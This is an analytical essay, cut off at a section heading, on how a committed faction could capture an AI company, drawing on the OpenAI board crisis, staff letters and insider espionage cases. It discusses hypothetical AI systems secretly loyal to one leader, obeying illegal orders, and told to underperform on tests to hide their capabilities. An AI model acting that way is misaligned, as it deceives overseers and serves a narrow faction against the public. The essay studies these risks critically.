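Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, and that about 30,000 agents were running at once. An agent is a copy of a model that uses tools, such as a code editor, to carry out a multi-step task. Anthropic had almost six agents running for every employee, although many agents work on small tasks and the comparison with people is loose. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic said that no part of the work it had measured was fully autonomous.

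The registration statement contains larger figures. In September, Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Mint, which reports both numbers, notes that the company wants to present itself as a model of productivity. The amount of code is also a poor measure of how much a company still depends on its engineers. Someone has to decide what to build and notice when the result is wrong, and engineers can do both without writing code.

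For a while, automation could make the remaining staff more powerful. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, so each resignation could now cost the company more. If AI does everything except one step that needs a person, the few people who can do that step can halt the process.

As AI takes over more of the work, a leader has fewer people to win over. Anthropic now has 5,300 employees. If one in ten would stay whatever the leaders did, those 530 people could not do all the company's work. But if AI did nine-tenths of it, they would be enough, provided they had the right skills. Employees' refusal to cooperate could therefore stop working as a check on leaders while a tenth of the work still needed humans. The 4,770 people who left could still tell outsiders what they knew, but their knowledge would become outdated.

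A committed faction would reach this point sooner than an ordinary chief executive. If a quarter of the staff were members, the faction would only need to automate the other three-quarters of the work.

### Singular loyalty

Replacing staff with AI systems would be less dangerous if the systems refused what the staff would have refused. Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. They expect pressure to make the systems follow laws and ethical norms, especially in government and the armed forces, where many people would be watching. But they worry that leaders might still get an AI workforce that openly puts those leaders first.

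Chief executives have ordinary reasons to want AI systems that do as they're told, since such systems are convenient. Executives also have wide latitude to automate AI development inside their own companies, and a competitor that automates first could pull ahead.

It is also hard to specify what an AI system should do instead of obeying. Leaders have legitimate authority, so a system that regularly refused their instructions would be useless. A model spec has to reconcile instructions, laws, norms and morality, and these conflict. It also has to specify how much legal risk the system may accept on the company's behalf, and whose view the system should follow if two authorities disagree about what is lawful. An AI system usually knows less about the situation than an employee would, and its owners can mislead it by giving it false information about recent events or training it on false claims.

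In a crisis, people might not stop to settle such questions. Davidson and colleagues imagine a military that rushes robots into service and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but doesn't specify which comes first. The robots would then obey some illegal orders, although nobody had explicitly designed them to. A company that believed a rival was about to overtake it could likewise fail to specify which instructions come first for a model that runs its research.

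Some leaders might prefer to rule out such loyalty, because a successor could use it against them. Davidson and colleagues cite George Washington, who chose not to seek a third term as president, and the US Senate, where a simple majority could abolish the filibuster but has left it in place. These examples are not very reassuring, because Washington's restraint depended on his own character, and a leader who believes that the world's future depends on winning now, as members of a committed faction are more likely to, will care less about precedent.

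The evidence for singular loyalty is mostly arguments and scenarios, since no company has handed its research to AI systems that answer to one person. The scenarios also require more precise control than xAI had over Grok 3. But obedience may be easier to train than opinions, because developers already train models to follow instructions and would only have to remove the exceptions.

If a company openly made its AI loyal to one person (a singular loyalty), employees could find out before it was in place. Some of them would have to write the spec, train the model and test whether it put that person first, and they could object while the company still needed them. They would have less opportunity later, because a leader whose AI workforce already obeyed without question could have it build successors with a secret loyalty, without any employee needing to know.

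### Exclusive access

An obedient AI workforce helps someone seize power only if their opponents lack one as good. In the interview, Davidson describes an attempted power grab as a long contest between a leader and the institutions that resist. Strong AI would help either side with strategy, so a leader who has it gains an advantage by keeping similar systems from those institutions. Davidson and colleagues call this exclusive access, and expect it to grow both between AI projects and within them.

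Cost is one reason that frontier AI development could become concentrated in a few projects. A 2025 paper reported that the cost of developing a frontier model was rising about 2.5-fold a year, and cited an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The paper also suggested that a government might merge several projects into one. A leading project could prolong its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging their training runs.

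The largest effect could come from automating AI research. Davidson estimated a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after full automation, software improvements alone would produce as much progress as the previous three years. In that case, a competitor four months behind would trail the leader by about as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT. This is one researcher's forecast, but the argument for a runaway leader depends heavily on it.

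Davidson and colleagues list several reasons why the number of frontier projects might grow instead. More than twenty groups trained models near the frontier after 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. Thieves may copy the weights of the best models, and rising profits will attract new companies. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was also falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a group with a third of the leader's budget can match today's best model in one year, and a group with a ninth can do so in two. The leader will have better models by then, so its lead will be shorter but will not disappear.

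The evidence from 2026 shows no project far ahead among released models. In early September, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same top score of 53 on its general index. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58. In late October, after a quarter in which Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI, thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. He expected OpenAI's next models to test that lead. Xiaomi reported in September that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the same index, ahead of the other leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use.

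Competitors may also be learning directly from the leader. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service. Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI developers that train their own models on Claude's answers. Anyone who wanted exclusive access to the model would have to stop selling it and give up the revenue that pays for the chips.

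These comparisons cover only models that companies have released, which is a serious gap. Anthropic, for example, developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, no rule required a company to tell the public what its internal models could do. Mythos would not have appeared on any list of publicly available models. A three-month delay also matters more if research speeds up, and thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to speed it up by having AI improve AI. Anthropic claims that it would lose to its competitors if it didn't, which gives all of these companies a reason to try.

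In Davidson and colleagues' forecast, access within a project narrows until a few executives can direct most of the computing power to systems that only they use. The executives could also hide how capable those systems are by instructing a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos, a powerful model, from the public on safety grounds supports part of this forecast. But Anthropic let its staff use the model, so thousands of people might have noticed if executives had misused it. The staff still needed the model for their work. If a company's researchers no longer needed such a model, the company could restrict it to executives without slowing its work.

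## When people with strong beliefs fought over AI companies

Between 2018 and 2026, founders, directors and employees of AI companies fought several times in public over what those companies should build and who should run them. These disputes are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether a committed minority could take over an AI project. But the sample is biased towards public fights, because a group that won quietly would not have needed an open letter, and nobody would have testified about it in court.

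### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

The best-documented fight began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board belonged to a nonprofit that governed all of OpenAI, including its investor-funded commercial arm. OpenAI (2023) said in its announcement that most directors were independent and that these directors held no shares. A majority of the board could remove any director without warning. Microsoft had no seat on the board, although it owned 49 per cent of the commercial arm, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article on the crisis.

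Three directors had left earlier that year, which reduced the board from nine members to six. Two of the six were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chairman. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Removing Altman took four votes, so Sutskever and all three outsiders had to agree. If Sutskever had sided with Altman, the board would have split three to three. On the old board of nine, four votes would have been one short of a majority.

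In sworn testimony from October 2025, available on LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but hadn't thought it feasible until the departures left a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. At the request of the three outside directors, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of persistent lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to those directors, in a disappearing email, because he believed that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

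On 16 November, the board voted to remove Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another newsletter account. He heard the next day on a video call, minutes before the public did, and most of OpenAI's managers found out from the announcement. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman, who had lost the chairmanship, resigned that day, as did three senior researchers.

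The directors had not prepared for resistance. Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. Instead, Murati and other executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain itself or resign, and threatened to quit if it did neither. The directors still said little about their reasons. On Sunday, they replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

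On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. The plan would have brought in other OpenAI employees too, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever later testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

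The directors gave way on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside review of the events. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message that OpenAI published, Altman told the staff that the company had not lost an employee or customer.

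The board's majority lost to 97 per cent of the staff, who could threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Without that offer, researchers who left would have needed to find another employer with enough chips to continue their work, and few existed. Microsoft had large data centres and had provided part of its $10 billion investment in OpenAI as computing credits.

The 745 signatures are also a poor measure of what employees believed. The crisis threatened a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so employees who held stock had money at stake. Toner later said many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Some presumably signed out of loyalty and some because everyone around them had, and the signatures don't show who signed for which reason.

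### A dispute over candour, or over beliefs about AI risk

The board's only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the participants say the cause was not a disagreement over AI risk, although many observers assumed that directors who feared the technology were trying to restrain a chief executive who wanted to sell it.

Toner described a pattern of behaviour, with no single cause, that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley spoke of a culture of lying and deceit and said the directors had little confidence that anyone was keeping them informed (Courthouse News, *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*). Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (The Standard,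 *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*). Altman denied that he was dishonest.

These accounts are less independent than the number of witnesses suggests. Sutskever got most or all of the screenshots in his memo from Murati, and he didn't check her stories with the other people in them. When a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. For instance, he thought he knew how Altman had handled the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model, but later realised he had only heard about it second-hand. But Toner had other complaints, including that Altman hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

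For the outside review, the law firm WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the firm found that the decision to remove Altman came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but in haste and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The company did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that restored Altman. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

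The argument that this was a clash of beliefs relies on what the directors did after the vote. At a meeting that weekend, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would go against its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought that would be true in some extreme hypothetical cases, but not in this one.

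Within a day or two of the dismissal, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, testified that Toner seemed the most supportive and that none of the other directors objected. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner disputed his account on social media. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Directors who cared only about Altman's honesty could have looked for a more honest chief executive, so their interest in merging with a rival known for its concern with safety suggests that they cared about AI risk as well.

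Distrust of the chief executive and beliefs about AI are more compatible as explanations than their supporters usually allow. McCauley said that the lying worried her more because the nonprofit's mission was to create artificial general intelligence, so the stakes would keep rising. A director who expects the company to build a dangerous technology has to rely on the chief executive's reports, and will tolerate fewer falsehoods than a director of an ordinary software firm would. The evidence supports distrust as the cause of the dismissal, while beliefs about AI probably explain why the directors thought the dismissal was worth risking the company.

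Those four directors were a loose faction. Sutskever had not often spoken to Toner or McCauley that year. He had expressed support, at least once, for removing Toner, after she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic. Days after voting with her to dismiss Altman, he disagreed with Toner over the merger and then signed the letter calling for her to resign. The group was patient and secretive, two of the advantages that people attribute to committed minorities, but it was united only on dismissing Altman. A bloc formula that treats members as a fixed set of votes would have correctly predicted that they would win the vote.

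It is hard to describe what they did as attempted capture, since they were using a legal power that existed to protect the mission. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, made nearly the opposite accusation in his 2024 lawsuit, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a money-making business behind his back. A jury rejected the claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The trial produced a great deal of sworn testimony, but the jury didn't rule on whether the claims were true. Musk announced an appeal, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported.

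The crisis complicates the case for relying on employees as a check. If the directors had been fanatics, people would now cite the staff letter as proof that a small group can't hold a company against its workforce, but the letter would have worked just as well for a dishonest chief executive whom the board was right to dismiss. The employees decided the outcome with little to judge by, because they hadn't seen the memo and the directors refused to explain themselves.

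### Leaving to found a rival

Some people who lose an argument inside an AI company leave and start their own company. Seven former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, after leaving over the previous months. They included Dario Amodei, who had led much of OpenAI's research, and his sister Daniela. The founders have generally said that the split was over how seriously to take safety and whether they could trust OpenAI's leadership to take it seriously.

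Sutskever also described a struggle over control in his testimony. His memo criticised Altman for failing to take a firm position when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright. He admitted he didn't know exactly what Amodei had asked for, and the memo listed Sutskever among the people on the other side of the dispute. If his account is right, the future founders of Anthropic first sought more power at OpenAI and left when they didn't get it.

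The people who left had trained some of the largest language models of the time, and they could train more if somebody paid for the chips. Investors who shared their concerns paid first. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, led a $124 million funding round in 2021. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent donor to effective altruist causes, led a $580 million round the following year. Amazon and Google, which had commercial reasons to invest, later provided far more.

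Musk had left after a cruder contest for control of OpenAI. Altman testified that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he controlled it and then died, and that Musk suggested control might pass to his children. Altman also said that Musk repeatedly tried to have Tesla, his car company, absorb OpenAI. Sutskever admired Musk but found his push for a controlling stake aggressive. Altman had an obvious interest in portraying the man suing him this way. But it is clear enough that the other founders refused to give Musk control, that he reduced his funding and left, and that OpenAI had to find money elsewhere. Musk founded xAI in 2023.

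Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. He testified that his big new vision was better suited to a new company.

A committed group can leave and start its own company instead of deceiving or outvoting anyone, which is evidence against the simplest version of the capture argument. Amodei and his colleagues could never have won control of OpenAI with seven people. At Anthropic, they set the terms from the beginning and have kept their majority of ordinary shareholder votes. Founding a company isn't capture, but one that starts with a like-minded core may contain fewer people who would object if that core went wrong.

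Founding a rival AI company has become much more expensive since 2021. A group that wanted to train a frontier model in 2026 would need billions of dollars, which few investors would provide without a product to sell. People who would once have left may now have more reason to stay and fight.

### Pressure from staff

In 2018, a minority of Google's employees changed the company's policy without winning a vote or taking control of it. Google was supplying AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Several thousand employees signed a letter demanding that the company withdraw from what they called the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would let the contract lapse the next year. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

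Those employees had little formal power. Tens of thousands of their coworkers hadn't signed, and Google's founders controlled the shareholder votes. But management gave up little by agreeing, since the contract was tiny next to Google's revenue, and refusing risked losing AI researchers, who were scarce and could easily find other jobs. The success lasted until 2025, when Google removed the commitment on weapons from its principles.

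A similar argument returned in 2026, when the US military pressed AI companies to relax limits on how it could use their models. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting those limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They wrote that officials were trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and that this tactic worked only if nobody knew where the others stood. Soldiers in a coup face the same coordination problem, with the plotters in the government's role. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Staff at the two competitors had managed to coordinate, but their letter could not stop a third company from accepting the work.

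The largest such statement so far, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted the means to slow development if it became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. Of the first 1,134 signers, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list from the day the statement appeared (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total soon reached 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

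According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Describing this as pressure from below would therefore be misleading. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first signers didn't want their names on it.

The number of signers in 2026 is less impressive beside the 2023 letter. OpenAI and Anthropic together had close to 10,000 employees in 2026. Even if every signer had worked at one of those two companies, they would have made up about one in eight of the staff, and many worked at Google or Meta instead. In 2023, nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to resign over a single demand that the board could meet the same day. The 2026 signers made no threats and wanted something from a government, so a company could endorse their letter without giving up much.

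Jakub Pachocki resigned from OpenAI in 2023 in support of Altman, but in 2026, as its chief scientist, he signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI down. Sorting OpenAI's staff into safety advocates and accelerationists by the side they took in 2023 would have misclassified him.

### How a team lost its place

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, another senior researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years.

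The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power for its research and that the company had come to put products ahead of safety. Altman acknowledged at the time that OpenAI had more to do on safety. Leike then joined Anthropic.

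The members of OpenAI's Superalignment team had strong convictions, but they lost to whoever allocated the chips. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, but no outside body could enforce the promise, and the team had no power to take its share. The team also lost protection in November 2023, when Sutskever and the directors most likely to ask about the promise left the board.

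Commercial pressure, rather than a rival faction, may have pushed the team out. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how Meta, Google and Twitter all hired idealistic staff to build safeguards, and supported them until executives lost interest and commercial incentives took over. When some of those staff spoke out, the company would break up the team and declare that its work was now everyone's responsibility. In this account, executives don't need to share a doctrine for this to happen, as long as they keep favoring work that brings in money when they set budgets.

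Departing staff weren't always free to say why they left. OpenAI's exit agreements barred criticism of the company, and people who refused to sign risked losing their shares, until journalists exposed the terms that May. Weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in a public letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from warning the public. Six of them remained anonymous, according to The Hill. A faction in charge of a company could likewise use money to keep departing opponents from telling anyone what they had seen.

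### Effective altruism

Three groups with shared beliefs come up repeatedly in accounts of these fights. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, often by calculation, how to do the most good, has the most documented presence. Many members prioritize preventing AI from causing human extinction. Some also hold longtermism, the view that decisions should give more weight to effects on the far future than to effects on people alive now.

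The evidence on positions is mostly about individual careers and grants. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Toner, who joined the board in 2021, had worked for the foundation, and McCauley had been a trustee of a charity that housed effective altruist projects. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and later went to work at Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about many of these connections during his deposition, evidently to suggest that Toner had favoured a rival. Sutskever confirmed the family ties but knew only vaguely of Toner's link to the foundation.

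These connections are closer than most companies would want between a director and a competitor, but they don't show that anyone gave or followed instructions. Only two of the four directors who dismissed Altman had clear ties to the movement, and they needed the votes of D'Angelo and Sutskever.

Müller and Spielkamp make a broader case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch. They argue that longtermists multiply even a small probability of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, so the result outweighs any present harm and human rights can never take priority. They also allege that effective altruist money and personnel have moved into politics. Their main example is an Open Philanthropy-funded fellowship that placed one adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became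 one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

This shows access, at least. Müller and Spielkamp take it as proof of direct influence, but they don't identify any decision that Heinrich made differently because of Katz, and many industries and charities pay for similar fellowships. Müller and Spielkamp also put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million, which is a large sum for a small field, though Microsoft invested about thirty times as much in OpenAI.

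Their more interesting argument is that longtermism suits AI companies. Concern about a distant catastrophe doesn't threaten this year's profits, so executives can adopt it and appear responsible without addressing the harm their products already do. If that is right, much of the movement's influence would not appear in a list of boardroom fights, because managers wouldn't oppose a doctrine that suits them. The argument is less convincing about the people in these disputes, since Toner and McCauley were prepared to put an $86 billion company at risk and Leike gave up a senior post.

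Effective altruists commonly reply that their movement is a way of asking questions and has no party line. Members do disagree sharply about AI. Some build frontier models, while others think nobody should. Many people with ties to the movement also reject the label, including Daniela Amodei, who said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. That may be sincere, and it may also reflect the movement's reputation after Bankman-Fried's conviction for fraud. Members are hard to count when so many people reject the label, and no frontier developer appears to have published figures on how many of its staff belong. Claims that effective altruists dominate a particular company are therefore impressions, whether they come from critics or insiders.

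### Accelerationism and the succession of humanity by AI

Accelerationists hold that faster technological progress is good in itself, or at least that delay does more harm than it prevents. The current movement, which calls itself "effective accelerationism" as a play on effective altruism, grew on social media from 2022. Its best-known text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the investor Marc Andreessen published in October 2023, a month before the OpenAI crisis. He argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and compared this to murder.

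Critics think such writing is so morally certain that it leaves no room for precaution. Müller and Spielkamp also think it has more in common with longtermism than either side admits, because both draw attention to a transformed future and away from the people AI affects now. Andreessen has answered the charge of recklessness with the same argument about lives lost. His manifesto lists enemies, but he specifies that they are ideas, not people. The text gives evidence of certainty but not of the other two elements of fanaticism.

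There is even less evidence of an organised accelerationist group inside a frontier developer. Investors and founders have put the movement's slogan in their online profiles, but this takes little effort and doesn't commit them to anything. Accelerationists may have had less need to organise, because a company under commercial pressure moves quickly anyway. When executives cut a safety team's computing budget, an outsider can't tell whether they did it because they believed in accelerationism or because they wanted to ship a product.

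The view that AI should succeed humanity has the fewest known supporters. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn from reward, has argued that people should prepare for succession by AI, which he regards as inevitable, and not fear it. He compares advanced AI to humanity's children. Critics answer that parents don't expect their children to replace other people's children, and that nobody has asked the rest of humanity for its consent. Sutton argues for his position openly, and he doesn't run a frontier project.

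The most important allegation here concerns Larry Page, the Google co-founder whose Alphabet shares carry extra votes. Musk has often said that Page once called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital life, and that this exchange was one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI. This is a competitor's account of a private conversation, and a remark at a party is weak evidence of what someone would do with a company. But the number of people who hold such a belief is a poor guide to its influence. A thousand employees who held it would have to persuade or deceive their managers before it affected a model, whereas one person who controlled the shareholder votes could appoint managers who shared it.

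## What a few insiders can do in secret

Most of the disputes over AI companies became public because the people involved needed a board vote, a court or hundreds of signatures. An insider who expects to lose such a dispute can act in secret instead. They might pass the project's secrets to an outside group, which would leave the project under the same management. They might use its models for the faction's ends, giving the faction help that its opponents may not have. Or they might alter a model's values, which could amount to capture if the change lasts.

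### The atomic spies

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its height. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each of them to know only what their job required, and most did not know what they were helping to make. Investigators checked people's backgrounds before they started secret work. Even so, at least two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, gave the Soviet Union information about the design.

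Klaus Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year, after Hitler came to power. MI5, the British security service, had a report that he was a communist, but it came from a German consul, and officers gave it little weight. Britain was short of physicists and let him work on its bomb programme from 1941. He contacted Soviet intelligence within months. When he moved to the United States at the end of 1943, American officials relied on British assurances about him.

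Theodore Hall was 18 when the Manhattan Project recruited him from Harvard, so investigators had little past to examine. In October 1944, while Hall was on leave in New York, he and a college friend, Saville Sax, sought out Soviet contacts and offered them information. Hall later explained that he had feared what the United States might do if it alone had atomic weapons.

Neither man spied for money, and Fuchs turned down the cash his American courier offered. Investigators vetting staff often look for debts, expensive habits or unexplained income, and they would have found none of these. They might have found the two men's political views, but many physicists of that generation were on the left and never spied.

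Compartments did less to stop Fuchs and Hall than Groves had hoped. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had persuaded him to let scientists there discuss their work across groups, because they couldn't design a bomb without one another's results. Fuchs did calculations for the plutonium bomb, and Hall worked on experiments for it. In June 1945, Fuchs gave his courier a detailed description of the weapon. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it a year or two.

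Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other, so Soviet officers could compare two independent reports, and neither man could betray the other. Their colleagues didn't catch them. American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949 from wartime Soviet messages, and he confessed in January 1950, more than eight years after he had started spying. He was sentenced to 14 years in prison. The same messages implicated Hall, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and officials didn't want to reveal in court that they had broken the code. The public learned about him only in the mid-1990s.

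Insiders can leak a project's secrets without being fanatics. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs had begun to doubt Soviet policy before he confessed, and Hall was a teenager worried about an American monopoly on the bomb.

AI researchers also need one another's results, so dividing a frontier project's staff into compartments will slow its work. Its model weights are easier to steal than a bomb design, and they are the finished product. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium after stealing the design, whereas someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

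### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented recent theft from a leading AI developer had a more ordinary motive. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. This information would have been useful to a company that wanted to train large models, though he didn't take any model weights.

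Ding was also looking for work in China. Prosecutors said a young technology company called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer a few months after he started copying files. In 2023, he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could copy and improve on Google's computing platform. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used Ding's identification card to make him appear to be at his desk, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

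Google didn't notice the copying while it was going on. According to the first indictment, it detected a later batch of uploads in December 2023 and questioned Ding, who said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He resigned that month. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, searched its records, and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one.

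In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains. Ding's lawyer had argued that he never used the documents, shared them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

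On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison. The guidelines suggested at most six months, but he thought that range didn't reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other companies linked to it, and China's commerce ministry objected, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

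Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme, and wrote in his application that he planned to help China's computing power reach an international level. He may have written this out of patriotism, or because applicants usually write such things. Nearly everything else in the case suggests that he wanted to run a company. That ambition also helped to expose him, because he needed investors and had to advertise what he knew, including on a stage in Beijing. A believer who wanted only to give the files away could have avoided that publicity.

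The former engineer's theft from Google was described in the August ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That should worry AI companies more than a brilliant theft would, because it still went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with more security staff than most.

### How long a group can keep a secret

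Ding and the atomic spies needed to confide in few people. A faction that wants to take over a project usually needs more help, and each additional member is another person who might talk. The project's secrecy keeps journalists and regulators from seeing what the faction is doing, and if the project is divided into compartments, colleagues in other compartments may not see it either. But the faction still has to hide from the people it works with every day.

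Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on how the size of a group affects its ability to keep a secret. He is a physicist who wanted to show that scientists could not have faked the Moon landings or climate change without somebody talking. His formula gives the chance L that a secret comes out within t years when N people know it:

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

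p is the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody does so in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person does. Grimes uses that chance as the average number of leaks per year. The exponential gives the chance of no leak over t years, and subtracting it from one gives the chance of exposure.

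To estimate p, he took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did. The lowest estimate, about 4.09 in a million, came from PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. It was based on 30,000 people and six years of secrecy. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure. A scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the FBI gives an estimate about 60 times as high as the one from PRISM.

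The table shows the chance of exposure within five years at the lowest and highest of these rates. The row for 5,300 people represents a secret known to everyone at a company the size of Anthropic in September 2026.

| People who know | Lowest rate (4.09 in a million) | Highest rate (245 in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 5,300 | 10% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

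At the lowest rate, a group of 10,000 is about 900 times as likely to be found out as a group of ten. Grimes points out that this count should include only the people who understand the secret, not everyone who contributes. Ten engineers could therefore keep a plan quiet even if they needed 200 colleagues to do harmless-looking parts of it. Dividing a project into compartments makes this easier, because colleagues don't expect to know what their work is for.

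### What is wrong with the numbers

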